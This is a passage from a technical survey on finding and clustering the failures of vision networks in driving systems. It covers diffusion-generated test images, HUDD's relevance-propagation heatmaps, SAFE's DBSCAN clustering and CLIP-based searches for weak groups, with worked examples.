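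Those comparisons still used Pix2PixHD, which needs label maps. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with CycleGAN, which learns to turn simulator images into realistic ones without matched pairs. The median after retraining was 0.51 with mirroring, and the researchers did not consider the difference from DESIGNATE's 0.53 tangible.

ORBIT's images need human labels before anyone can retrain on them. The search scores indicate that the network is probably wrong, but not what the right output would be. CycleGAN may also leave out a rock that the simulator placed, so the simulator's own records might not match the picture. For a safety analysis, Attaoui and Pastore suggest clustering the images and labelling only a few from each group. For retraining, people would have to label the whole archive, which held about 740 images per run with mirroring. The Mars simulator in the experiments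 could produce labels, however, so the study does not show how much work labelling by hand would take.

### Generating tests from text

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 replaces or supplements the simulator with diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in steps, often guided by a text description. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) surveys diffusion models that generate scenarios instead of images, producing road layouts, starting positions for traffic, or vehicle movements that follow user-chosen rules. A conventional simulator can then render the scenario and supply the correct answers, but its images still look simulated.

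Other models generate the pictures themselves. GAIA-1, developed by the British company Wayve, produces driving video from text, images or sensor data, according to *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025). Such models have no built-in physics, so a collision in their video might never happen on a real road.

*Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* avoids this by leaving the physics to a simulator and altering only the camera images. Diffusion models take roughly one to two seconds per image, which is too slow to use while the car drives. The researchers therefore trained a faster GAN to reproduce their output. It took 12 milliseconds per image and lengthened a test run by only 2%. Across 108 simulated drives with four lane-keeping networks, they recorded 600 failures, in which the car left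 its lane or hit something. The simulator's own weather and lighting options revealed about a twentieth as many. After retraining on the altered images, the networks had 35.2% fewer failures on average under the simulator's own conditions.

Adding up the study's results by method shows that 411 of the 600 failures came from "instruction editing", in which the diffusion model may alter the whole image. Human judges rated these images the least realistic, and the automatic check on road shape rejected about 48% of them. A safer method, "inpainting", keeps the road pixels and repaints the rest. The check rejected fewer than 1% of the inpainted images, but inpainting produced only 97 of the failures. The total of 600 therefore probably overstates how many failures would occur on real roads.

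The same study includes a smaller test in CARLA with InterFuser, a driving system that uses three cameras and a laser scanner. InterFuser ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles with repainted camera views, but did neither with the original views.

*DILLEMA* (2025) adds a language model to help decide what to change in an image. Human judges checked whether the important objects were still there after the changes. On the questions where the judges reached a consensus, roads were preserved in 98.9% of cases and vehicles in all of them, but pedestrians in only 84.6%. The pedestrian figure reflects just two losses in 13 questions, but each loss makes the test image's label seriously wrong.

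SeFaR, the method of Mozumder and colleagues, starts from a requirement in plain language, such as "if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front, and in the same lane, the car will not accelerate". An image-editing model changes one feature that should not matter, such as the colour of the vehicle ahead, and the software checks whether the network still meets the requirement. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, then describes the differences between the original images and those that caused failures. The software groups similar descriptions and focuses the next round of edits on the features they mention.

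In tests of a driving network trained in CARLA, painting the vehicle ahead green broke the rule 39.7% of the time, painting it blue 11.3%, and changing it to a truck 10.5%. The search also found teal, which was not on the researchers' list of colours. On average across all the networks, 16.3% of tests revealed a failure. Each group of failures comes with a named feature, whereas engineers using HUDD or SAFE have to work out the feature from the images.

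Changing the whole background had a much larger effect, and in one case the network passed only 9.7% of tests. The network was trained on simulator images, so this may mostly reflect how different the new backgrounds were from its training data. Separate classifiers judged that the edited driving images still met the conditions of the requirement 91.3% of the time. The lowest rate for any feature was 71.4%, for edits to the density of trees. Mozumder and colleagues inspected some of the rejected images and concluded that the classifiers had been too strict.

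*DualDiff* (2025) generates driving images from a layout of objects and checks them by running existing perception networks on them. If those networks find the objects where the layout put them, the image is probably right. This check is reasonable for training images, but it is a problem for images meant to test another network. When a perception network misses an object, either the image or the network could be wrong, and the check doesn't show which. Filtering test images this way would remove images where a pedestrian is missing, but also images with correctly drawn pedestrians that networks tend to miss.

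## Grouping failures by the network's internal relevance scores

HUDD groups failure-inducing images by how much each unit of the network contributed to each wrong answer. It assumes that failures with the same cause involve the same units. If drooping eyelids cause a gaze detector's errors, units that respond to eyelids should contribute strongly to the wrong answer in all of those images, whatever the lighting or eye colour. Fahmy and colleagues use the network's inner layers instead of the pixels because these layers tend not to respond to details such as the background.

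### Passing a score back through the layers

HUDD measures these contributions with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The network first processes the image as usual, while software records how active each unit is. LRP then takes the score of the answer the network chose, which for a failure is the wrong answer, and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit divides its score among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions. A unit *i* in the lower layer therefore receives

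Rᵢ = Σₗ (zᵢₗ / Σₘ zₘₗ) × Rₗ

where R is a relevance score, *l* runs over the units in the layer above, and *m* runs over all the units in *i*'s own layer. The contribution zᵢₗ of unit *i* to unit *l* is, in a simple linear layer, the activity of *i* multiplied by the weight of the connection. Negative weights count as zero.

Suppose an upper unit has a relevance score of 10 and three lower units feed into it. Their activities are 2, 1 and 3, and their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and −0.5. Their contributions are 1.2, 0.3 and 0, because a negative product counts as 0. The score is split in proportion to these contributions, so the lower units receive 8, 2 and 0. If another upper unit, with a score of 5, passes them 0, 1 and 4, their totals are 8, 3 and 4. These add up to 15, the sum of the two upper scores. Keeping the total relevance the same as it is passed back is called conservation.

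A layer's heatmap consists of the scores of all its units. The AlexNet layer with 256 maps of 169 units has a 169-by-256 heatmap, and a later layer has a single column of 4,096 scores. Fahmy and colleagues chose LRP because it gives a score to every unit in every layer. Black-box methods produce heatmaps only for the input pixels, and some other methods leave most entries empty.

A network that outputs positions has no winning class from which to trace relevance back. For the face-landmark network, Fahmy and colleagues started from the landmark with the largest error, and clustered the failures separately for each of seven parts of the face. This produced 71 clusters, compared with 14 to 20 for the other five networks. Engineers working on a driving network would similarly have to choose which point on the planned path to explain.

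### Measuring the distance between two heatmaps

Scores in one layer may be much larger than scores in another. HUDD therefore rescales each layer with min-max normalisation:

normalised score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The lowest and highest scores are those in that layer across all the failure-inducing images, so every normalised score lies between 0 and 1.

HUDD then calculates the Euclidean distance between each pair of heatmaps. It subtracts one heatmap from the other unit by unit, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. For example, three images might have the 2 by 2 heatmaps A = (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0), B = (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0) and C = (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9), written row by row.

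| Pair | Sum of squared differences | Distance | Ward cost of merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| B and C | 1.50 | 1.22 | 0.75 |
| A and C | 1.66 | 1.29 | 0.83 |

A and B both rely mainly on the first unit, whereas C relies on the fourth.

### Merging images into clusters

Agglomerative clustering starts with every image in its own cluster and merges two clusters at a time until only one is left. HUDD uses Ward linkage, which merges the pair that least increases the spread within clusters. The spread is the sum of squared distances between each heatmap and the average heatmap of its cluster. The last column of the table gives the increase for each merge. A and B merge first, which increases the spread by 0.01. Adding C to them increases it by 1.05, about a hundred times as much, which suggests that C belongs in a separate cluster.

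HUDD computes the distance between every pair of failures in each layer, and the gaze detector's 5,371 failures form 14.4 million pairs. The clustering step took between 40 minutes and 14 hours, depending on the network. A single run gives a grouping for every possible number of clusters. With k-means, a common alternative, the number must be set in advance, so engineers would have to run it repeatedly to find a good number.

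### Choosing the number of clusters and the layer

To decide where to stop merging, HUDD scores each grouping by its weighted intra-cluster distance (WICD):

WICD = (1/k) × Σⱼ (nⱼ/n) × dⱼ

Here k is the number of clusters, nⱼ/n is the share of the images in cluster *j*, and dⱼ is the average distance between pairs of images in that cluster. A cluster of one image has no pairs, so its dⱼ counts as zero here. In the example, the WICD is 0.88 with all three images together, 0.05 with A and B in one cluster and C in another, and 0 with three separate clusters. Nearly all of the drop in WICD comes from the first split, so two clusters are a sensible choice.

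With thousands of images, the WICD falls more gradually. HUDD estimates how steeply it falls at each number of clusters and picks the number where that slope changes most sharply, called the "knee point". Beyond this point, additional clusters mostly break small groups into tiny ones. Weighting by size makes the knee easier to see, because splitting a small cluster barely changes the WICD.

HUDD repeats the procedure for every layer and keeps the clusters from the layer with the lowest WICD, on the assumption that tighter clusters are more likely to have a single cause. But the score also favors layers with more clusters. The shares nⱼ/n add up to one, so the sum is already an average before HUDD divides it by k. The extra division gives a layer with 20 clusters half the score of a layer with ten equally tight ones.

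Distances also grow with the size of the layer. If two heatmaps differ by 0.01 at every unit, the distance between them is 0.64 in a layer of 4,096 units and 2.08 in one of 43,264. Min-max normalisation does not correct for this. It also lets one extreme score in a layer squeeze all the others together, which makes the clusters look tighter. The rule may therefore favour a layer for reasons unrelated to the causes of the failures.

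### Do similar heatmaps imply a similar cause?

*Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events* (2022), a later paper that builds on HUDD, states the premise that inputs with the same root cause should lead to similar heatmaps. If that is false, inputs with one cause are scattered over many clusters. Engineers also need the converse, that similar heatmaps imply the same cause, because otherwise a single cluster could mix several causes.

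The gaze detector provides some support for both. The cluster of eyes looking straight ahead contains several different wrong answers, including "top centre" and "top left". Another cluster also contains images wrongly labelled "top centre", but there the gaze was close to the boundary with "top right". HUDD therefore does more than sort the images by the network's answer, though these examples are hand-picked.

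Attaoui and colleagues ran a more demanding test in their 2023 comparison. They took images that the networks handled correctly and spoiled them in known ways, such as with blur, noise, darkness or a mask over the mouth. They measured the purity of each cluster, which is the share of its images that have the cluster's most common cause. Nine methods that used HUDD's heatmaps had average purities of 49% to 63%. The method they recommended, which compares the appearance of the images, reached 94.3%.

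(Another table in the same study gives 99% for the best of the nine heatmap methods on three of the networks. The detailed results for those networks average 65.5%, and the study's own discussion agrees with the lower figure.)

Attaoui and colleagues suggest that heatmaps cannot capture causes that affect the whole image. A blurred face with a shadow over the mouth may produce a different heatmap from a blurred face with a shadow over the eyes, even though blur caused both failures. This is plausible, but the results offer little direct support for it. Half of the causes added to the head-pose images, such as masks and sunglasses, cover only part of the face. The best heatmap method still reached only 68.3% purity on the head-pose images, compared with 69.6% for the gaze detector, where every added cause affected the whole image. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the head-pose test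 had eight added causes to separate and the gaze test had four.

Heatmaps did much better on failures already in the test sets. One of the nine methods reached an average purity of 92%, the highest of any method tested, compared with 87% for the recommended one. Many of these failures involve something specific, such as a gaze angle near a boundary, so the same few units may well be responsible each time. The premise therefore seems to hold better for some causes than for others, and engineers do not know in advance which kind of cause they are dealing with.

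None of these figures comes from HUDD's original algorithm, agglomerative clustering. Attaoui and colleagues dropped it after a pilot on the head-pose network, in which it separated the images much less clearly than other algorithms did. They kept HUDD's heatmaps but used other algorithms to group them.

### Whether the relevance scores are right

Even a perfect clustering algorithm would fail if the heatmaps were misleading. A heatmap is faithful if the units with high scores are the ones that drove the output. Conservation does not guarantee faithfulness, because a rule that divided every score equally among all the units below would conserve relevance without showing which units drove the output.

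Ignoring negative weights also blurs the differences between answers, because each step back through the network then works like averaging. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its score to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other. A score that starts entirely on the left becomes (0.6, 0.4), then (0.52, 0.48), then (0.504, 0.496). A score that starts entirely on the right ends up as (0.496, 0.504), so after three layers the heatmaps for two opposite answers are almost the same. The effect should be weaker in a convolutional layer, where each unit connects only to a small patch. Still, heatmaps from early layers may reflect what was active in the image more than why the network chose its answer.

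LRP also explains only why the wrong answer scored highly, not why the right answer scored lower. In a dark image, the cause may be that the network failed to detect the pupil. An undetected feature activates no units, so LRP cannot assign it any relevance.

The distance measure is sensitive to where a feature appears in the image, because it compares heatmaps unit by unit. In a convolutional layer, each unit covers a particular position, so if the same feature appears slightly further to the right, the relevance moves to different units. Moving the main score in A one place along gives (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0), which is 1.13 away from A, nearly as far as C. This probably matters little for images cropped to a single eye, but it could matter a lot for road images, where a pedestrian may appear anywhere.

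### Access, layer rules and noise

HUDD needs the network's weights and the activity of its units. A carmaker that buys a finished camera system may receive only the outputs, and would then need the supplier's help to use HUDD.

The network's code must also include the backward pass for LRP. Fahmy and colleagues supply two ready-made networks with their tool, AlexNet for classification and KPNet for outputs such as positions. Engineers with a different design must add the backward pass themselves, following published guidelines. LRP needs a dedicated rule for each type of layer (*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, 2025). The 2023 comparison used existing code for pooling, linear and convolutional layers, so a network with any other type of layer would need more work.

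Large heatmaps also contain a lot of noise. Fahmy and colleagues count it as an advantage that LRP does not leave most entries empty, but this means that thousands of units can have small scores that vary for no important reason. In the largest layer, such tiny differences produce a distance of 2.08. Two heatmaps that differ only in four units, which score 0 in one and 1 in the other, are only 2 apart, even though those four units may be the ones that matter.

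The 2023 results suggest that HUDD's heatmaps contain useful information that the raw distances don't capture. Attaoui and colleagues counted an added cause as covered if it made up at least 90% of some cluster. Clustering the full heatmaps with DBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense groups, covered 30.0% of the causes. Coverage rose to 76.7% when UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar items close together, first compressed each heatmap to two numbers. A simpler compression to ten numbers lowered coverage to 15.8%, so having fewer numbers isn't enough by itself.

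*Supporting Safety Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Automated Debugging and Repair* (Fahmy, 2023) lists an extended version of HUDD that also uses UMAP and DBSCAN. This version covered every added failure cause on all six networks, a large improvement on the original heatmaps, but it could still have produced many mixed clusters alongside the good ones.

### Relevance scores for transformer networks

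Many newer networks, including the gaze network of Cao and colleagues, are transformers. The rules for AlexNet do not cover their attention layers, where the network calculates new attention weights for every input to set how much each part of it counts.

*XAI for Transformers* (2022) found that, under a simpler method, conservation breaks in the attention layers and in the normalisation layers, which rescale the units' activity. It therefore treats the attention weights and the rescaling factors as constants during the backward pass. Programmers can do this by marking those values as constant, without writing a separate rule. An attention layer then behaves like a linear layer, so the formula above applies with attention weights in place of trained ones. But *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* points out that early versions of LRP for transformers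 did not pass relevance through the fully connected blocks between the attention layers.

Treating attention weights as constants also leaves out why the network attended to one place and not another. That could hide the cause of a failure, for example if a gaze network focused on an eyebrow instead of the pupil. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, divides the relevance between the attention weights and the content they act on. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) contrasts it with CP-LRP, which passes no relevance through the attention weights. The two methods can give different heatmaps for the same image, which might lead HUDD to produce different clusters.

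The "leave-one-out" in that title measures importance more directly, by removing one part of the input and checking how much the output changes. Where LRP gives a different result, there is reason to doubt that its heatmap is faithful. LRP's rules are also still changing. The subtitle of *Revisiting LRP* (2025) calls positional attribution, or relevance for where something is in the input, the "missing ingredient" in explaining transformers.

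LRP has at least become easier to program. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes relevance in one backward pass with small changes at certain layers. The result matches a standard form of LRP apart from a rescaling of each layer. HUDD's normalisation would cancel out this rescaling if the factor were the same for every image. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies AttnLRP to models that process images and text together, so the technique now works on networks far larger than AlexNet. The paper still describes specialised rules as necessary for stable and faithful scores.

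This work removes much of the difficulty with layer rules, but engineers still need access to the network's internals, and noise may get worse. ViT-Base, a common vision transformer of moderate size, produces about 151,000 numbers per layer for each image, 3.5 times as many as the large AlexNet layer. The transformer papers use relevance scores for other purposes, such as explaining language models, reducing hallucinations and finding causal links in time series. They do not test whether a transformer's heatmaps are similar for failures with the same cause, as HUDD would require.

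## Grouping failures by the appearance of the images

SAFE needs only the failure-inducing images, so unlike HUDD, it doesn't require access to the internals of the network that failed. A second, unrelated network turns each image into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm finds places where many of these lists are close together.

### Turning an image into 256 numbers

The second network is VGG16, a 16-layer convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled with 1,000 kinds of object. SAFE ignores VGG16's guess at the object and keeps 512 numbers from near the end of the network. Attaoui and colleagues chose VGG16 because most of the alternatives produce more numbers per image, and the 19-layer version is slower. (Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024), in *SAFE*, a short paper on the software, give 4,096 numbers instead of 512. VGG16 has layers of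 both sizes, so the two papers may describe different layers.)

Many of the 512 numbers rise and fall together, so they contain some of the same information. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the images differ most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. SAFE keeps each image's position along the first 256 directions. Attaoui and colleagues tried every power of two from 2 to 256. The largest, 256, gave the best clusters, so a larger value might have worked better.

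### Finding dense groups with DBSCAN

DBSCAN, the clustering algorithm, treats each image as a point and has two settings, a radius and a minimum number of points. It sorts the points into three types:

- A core point has at least the minimum number of points within the radius, counting itself.
- A border point has too few points around it but lies within the radius of a core point.
- A noise point is neither of these and belongs to no cluster.

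Core points within the radius of each other share a cluster, and border points join the cluster of a nearby core point. The following example uses a radius of 0.5 and seven images, each reduced to a single number.

| Image | Value | Points within 0.5 | Type if the minimum is 3 | Type if the minimum is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2 | Border | Core |
| B | 1.4 | 3 | Core | Core |
| C | 1.8 | 3 | Core | Core |
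| D | 2.2 | 2 | Border | Core |
| E | 5.0 | 2 | Noise | Core |
| F | 5.1 | 2 | Noise | Core |
| G | 8.0 | 1 | Noise | Noise |

A and D are more than two radiuses apart, but they share a cluster because B and C link them. DBSCAN can therefore find clusters of any shape. Failures on images of a gradually turning head might form a long curve, which HUDD's Ward linkage would tend to cut into compact pieces. But a chain of small steps can also put two very different images in the same cluster.

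### Setting the radius and the minimum

To set the radius, SAFE measures the distance from each image to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances and looks for the point where they start to rise sharply. In the example, the sorted distances are 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 2.9. The jump comes after 0.4, so a radius slightly above 0.4 is sensible.

SAFE then runs DBSCAN with different minimums and keeps the grouping with the highest silhouette index. The index for image *i* is

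s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i))

Here a(i) is the average distance from the image to the others in its cluster, and b(i) is the average distance to the images in the nearest other cluster. The index runs from −1 to 1, and a high value means that the image is much closer to its own cluster. With a minimum of 2, image B has an a of 0.53 and a b of 3.65, so its index is 0.85. (The SAFE paper misprints the denominator as max(b(i) − a(i)), which would give every image an index of 1.)

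The silhouette index is an odd choice for DBSCAN because it gives higher scores to compact, round clusters. An image at one end of a long, curved cluster may be closer on average to a neighbouring cluster than to its own, which gives it a negative index. Also, if the average leaves out noise points, raising DBSCAN's minimum number of points can improve the score just by discarding images that don't fit well in any cluster.

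### The head-pose run

The head-pose network had 1,580 failures, so SAFE started from a table of 1,580 rows and 256 columns. It set the radius to 0.9 and the minimum to 9, and DBSCAN found 20 clusters. Some clusters contain heads turned so that one eye is hidden, and others contain heads close to the boundary between two classes. At five images per cluster, engineers would look at 100 images, or 6.3% of the failures. When Attaoui and colleagues repeated the process on ten separately trained head-pose networks, the number of clusters ranged from 20 to 30.

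SAFE can produce fewer clusters than HUDD. For the eyeglasses network, HUDD found 14, while SAFE found only two in every run, which are unlikely to separate the causes of about 800 failures.

### Cost compared with HUDD

The table below gives the time and memory that SAFE needs to extract VGG16 features from the images and that HUDD needs to generate heatmaps for them. SAFE's cluster counts are medians of ten runs, except the count for face landmarks, which comes from a single run.

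| Network | Time, SAFE (s) | Time, HUDD (s) | Memory, SAFE (MB) | Memory, HUDD (MB) | Clusters, SAFE | Clusters, HUDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 176 | 3,920 | 74.2 | 78,641 | 25 | 16 |
| Drowsiness | 160 | 958 | 4.1 | 3,551 | 26 | 14 |
| Head pose | 161 | 1,294 | 1.6 | 8,839 | 24 | 17 |
| Face landmarks | 210 | 1,883 | 0.82 | 11,981 | 64 | 71 |
| Eyeglasses | 149 | 1,059 | 13.2 | 5,989 | 2 | 14 |
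| Traffic signs | 152 | 2,335 | 1.6 | 16,744 | 9 | 20 |

SAFE was 6 to 22 times as fast as HUDD. For the gaze detector, HUDD's heatmaps took about a thousand times as much memory as SAFE's features, and more than twice the 32 GB in the computer that ran the experiments.

The times exclude clustering. Attaoui and colleagues say the remaining steps are either common to both methods or take a few seconds, which is hard to reconcile with the original experiments, where HUDD's clustering could take hours. They also say that HUDD's distance calculations took too long to repeat ten times. The table therefore probably understates how much faster SAFE is.

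The memory figures may not all cover the same images. At four bytes per number, 74.2 MB is exactly enough for the gaze detector's 72,500 new images, but 1.6 MB is only enough for the head-pose network's 1,580 failures.

### Rare failures discarded as noise

With a minimum of 9, eight almost identical failures that are far from all the others count as noise, so engineers never see them in a cluster. Images E and F in the example above also count as noise when the minimum is 3.

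Attaoui and colleagues discuss ten gaze failures in which the eye is in an unusual position. These form a cluster if the minimum is 10 or less and become noise if it is 11. They expect the minimum to stay at 10 or below in practice, because SAFE takes such small groups into account when setting it. A minimum in that range would keep a group of ten as a cluster, but not necessarily a group of five. A failure that is rare in the test set may be common on the road, or rare on the road but dangerous.

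The SAFE paper reports how many failures were core points but not how many were noise. For the drowsiness network, the median share of core points was 90%, so at most a tenth of the failures were noise in a typical run. For the head-pose network, it was only 22%, and the rest could be any mixture of border and noise points. A simple precaution would be to save the noise images in a separate folder and look through them, or to cluster them again with a lower minimum.

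Newer algorithms have not removed the problem. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool, developed with the car supplier Bosch, that uses HDBSCAN, a version of DBSCAN that handles groups of differing density better. Six experts in driver assistance tried the tool on everyday photographs. One noticed a dense patch on its map of failures that HDBSCAN had not turned into a cluster. The patch contained people with horses, and only 32% of the detector's "person" detections there were correct.

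### Whether appearance captures what confused the network

The main objection to SAFE is that it uses no information about the network under test except which images that network got wrong. If two networks failed on the same images for different reasons, SAFE would produce the same clusters for both. VGG16's features reflect what distinguishes objects in photographs, which is roughly what a person would notice. If a faint reflection in the eye caused the gaze detector to fail, the reflection might barely affect VGG16's features, and SAFE would group the images by something more conspicuous, such as the position of the head.

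Attaoui and colleagues acknowledge that SAFE should work better on objects that ImageNet covers. They argue that this is no obstacle for networks in cars because the 1,000 classes include cars, faces and eyes. The standard list includes several kinds of car but no class for faces or eyes. VGG16 can still respond to the edges and curves of an eye, but its training did not require it to distinguish one gaze direction from another.

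The experiments also used images cropped to an eye, a head or a traffic sign. For a full street photograph, VGG16's numbers would depend on the whole scene, and a missed pedestrian near the edge would hardly affect them. Attaoui and colleagues leave uncropped images to future work.

Another problem is that SAFE clusters only the failures. Suppose 30% of all drivers in the test set wear glasses, and so do 30% of the drivers in the failures. The network then fails equally often with and without glasses, but SAFE may still produce a neat cluster of drivers with glasses. To learn whether glasses matter, engineers would have to check how often the network handles drivers with glasses correctly. HUDD also clusters only failures, although its heatmaps at least show whether the units that respond to glasses contributed to the error.

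One argument for SAFE is that engineers must be able to see and describe a cause before they can collect matching images or plan a countermeasure. Grouping by appearance also separated known causes far better than heatmaps did in the group's 2023 comparison. However, those causes were all visible changes to the images, so the test suited a method based on appearance.

### Naming weak groups in words

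Research on "error slices" addresses some of these problems. An error slice is a set of images that share a describable feature and on which the network fails more often than average. Much of this work uses vision-language models such as CLIP, which consists of one network for images and another for text. Its developers trained the two together on captioned images so that an image and its caption produce similar lists of numbers. Software can then measure how well an image matches a phrase like "a person in dark clothing".

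In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) distinguish two kinds of method. Some cluster the failures first and then look for words to describe each cluster, while others describe every image first and then search for descriptions with high error rates. They argue that clustering first often produces mixed groups, because CLIP's embeddings combine many features and the ones relevant to the task may not stand out. The resulting descriptions can also be nonsense, such as "a photo of skiing at sandal".

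VISLIX clusters the images first, and its language model then writes an explanation for each group. According to one explanation, a dog detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog. Yan and colleagues think the detector more likely found only part of the dog.

Describing every image first also deals with the glasses problem, because the search compares error rates across all the images, including those the network handled correctly.

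### A search for pedestrians that networks miss

*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that describes the images first. The method starts from the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a driving function is meant to work.

1. **List the attributes.** Experts choose features that matter for safety. For pedestrians these include age, gender, skin colour, clothing colour, blur and whether something hides part of the person.
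2. **Crop the pedestrians.** Software cuts each pedestrian out of the street image and drops very small ones, which neither CLIP nor a person could label reliably.
3. **Label the crops.** CLIP compares each crop with phrases for the possible values, such as bright or dark clothing, and picks the best match. Labels that come with the data, such as whether a person is partly hidden, need no CLIP.
4. **Check the labels.** A person looks at 60 crops per CLIP label and estimates how often the label is right.
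5. **Correct the error rates.** Wrong labels mix the groups together and make them look more alike than they are, so software estimates what the rates would be with perfect labels.
6. **Search.** An algorithm called SliceLine scores every attribute value and every pair of values, using both the original and the corrected rates.

For step 5, let e₁ be the share of pedestrians missed among crops with a certain label and e₀ the share among the other crops. Let p₁ and p₀ be the shares of those two groups that CLIP put in the right place. The corrected rate is

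(p₀ × e₁ − (1 − p₁) × e₀) / (p₁ + p₀ − 1)

Suppose the network misses 10% of pedestrians that CLIP labels as wearing dark clothing and 4% of the rest, and that CLIP is right about 80% of the first group and 90% of the second. The corrected miss rate for dark clothing is (0.09 − 0.008) / 0.7, or 11.7%. A similar calculation gives 3.1% for the others. This correction assumes that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to the network's, but a dim image, for instance, could cause both to make mistakes. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that the assumption does not always hold.

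SliceLine's score balances how bad a group is against how small it is:

score = 0.95 × (e − ē)/ē − 0.05 × (N − n)/n

Here e is the group's error rate, ē is the average, n is the number of crops in the group and N is the total. Without the second term, the search would favour tiny groups with high error rates.

### What the search found

Gannamaneni and colleagues tested an object detector on BDD100k, a collection of driving images with many night scenes, and a segmentation network on Cityscapes. The two highest-ranked groups for each network were as follows.

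| Images | Group | Corrected share missed | Average share missed | Accuracy of the least reliable CLIP label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100k | Not blurry, partly hidden | 22.1% | 5.7% | 48% |
| BDD100k | Not blurry, dark clothing | 21.0% | 5.7% | 48% |
| Cityscapes | Adult, dark skin | 10.5% | 1.5% | 55% |
| Cityscapes | Dark skin, dark clothing | 9.2% | 1.5% | 55% |

The differences from the average are large, but the last column is a reason for caution. All five top groups on BDD100k include "not blurry", a label that was right only 48% of the time. It would also be strange if the detector missed sharp pedestrians more often than blurred ones. For this label, p₁ + p₀ − 1 is only 0.19, so the correction multiplies any observed difference by about five, even one due to chance.

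The label "dark skin" appears in all five top groups on Cityscapes, and its correction doubles the observed difference. The Cityscapes test also included the training images, which may explain the very low average, so a weakness could look quite different on streets the network has never seen.

Gannamaneni and colleagues checked the correction on celebrity portraits whose true attributes were known. The network had to recognise that each picture showed a person, and it often failed when the person wore a hat. For women in hats, the correction raised the estimated error rate from 38% to 61%, closer to the true 69%. For people in hats without a beard, the estimate rose from 33% to 69%, well above the true 51%. The researchers consider overestimates safer than underestimates, but overestimates can still lead engineers to work on the wrong problem.

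The portrait test also gives some support to the objection to SAFE. Spotlight, which clusters the tested network's own features, produced a top group that overlapped by 31% to 32% with each of the five weakest true groups. For two methods that cluster CLIP features, the overlap was 11% to 24%. This evidence comes from only one network and one group per method, and Spotlight does not describe in words what it finds.

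Other evidence confirms that detectors struggle with partly hidden pedestrians. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) tested pedestrian detectors and compared their miss rates when particular joints were hidden. Hiding a joint in the lower body raised the miss rate by 21.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.2 for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. A typical case of a hidden lower body is a pedestrian standing behind a parked car. "Partly hidden" is therefore too broad a name for the group, and an engineer who collected images of people with covered faces would miss most of the problem.

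### Testing whole sentences

Single attributes cannot express a relationship such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write possible causes of failure as full phrases. A vision-language model then scores, from 0 to 1, how well each object in the images fits each phrase. The software keeps a phrase if the network's error rate rises with the score. It rejected "very distant cars", for example, because the error rate showed no consistent trend.

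Zhang and colleagues built a test from about 12,000 images, including 3,769 from the driving collection KITTI, in which experts had defined the weak groups by hand. Among GH-ESD's ten best matches for each group, 73% belonged to it, compared with 63% for HiBug2. GH-ESD also used fewer descriptions, 102 against 3,666, and 74% of them were relevant to one of the experts' groups, compared with 36% for HiBug2.

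The test was easier than real use because Zhang and colleagues replaced every error outside the experts' groups with the correct answer. In a real test set, many failures fit no group, and a method has to avoid creating one for them.

### Limits of the vocabulary

A search over listed attributes can find only weaknesses tied to attributes that someone thought to list. HUDD and SAFE both produced a cluster for the gaze detector's missing "middle centre" category, but an attribute search would not have revealed it unless "looking straight ahead" was on the list. Letting a language model write the list helps, but Zhang and colleagues caution that the result may still be incomplete.

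The vision-language model may also fail to recognise a feature that is on the list. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) found two ways this happens. Sometimes the model's internal numbers do not capture the feature in a readily usable form. In other cases they do, but the model fails to connect the feature to the right words.

Even a correct description of an image may not match how the tested network represented it. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by translating the tested network's own features into CLIP's. If CLIP can identify the right object from the translated features, the network had represented the object well enough and the error arose in its final layer. Otherwise, the fault probably lies in the earlier layers.

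In a classifier of everyday objects, about 60% of the errors came from the final layer and 40% from the earlier ones. SAFE could not make this distinction because it never uses the tested network's features, which the translation and HUDD both need access to.

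## Whether a cluster reveals a cause

An engineer who looks through a cluster of failures can see what the images have in common, such as a turned head. That alone doesn't show that the turned head caused the failures, or how to prevent them. The name "root cause cluster" suggests that a cluster reveals the shared feature, the cause and the fix.

### Features, causes and defects

Fahmy and colleagues define the root cause of a defect as something whose removal would eliminate or at least reduce the defect. Their example is a network that labels most female doctors as nurses. The misclassified pictures share a feature, long hair. If changing only the hair makes the network label the pictures correctly, long hair is also a cause of the failures. But the defect that engineers can fix is in the training set, which has too few female doctors.

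A feature shared by a cluster of failures need not be their cause. The doctors that the network mislabels may all wear white coats, but so may the doctors it labels correctly. In that case, editing out the coats might not correct the errors.

Fahmy and colleagues describe root cause analysis for neural networks as characterising the inputs that lead to errors. This is a weaker standard than their own definition, because it requires describing the failures but not checking that removing the described feature helps.

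### Five gaze clusters and their remedies

Fahmy and colleagues illustrate HUDD with five clusters from the gaze detector.

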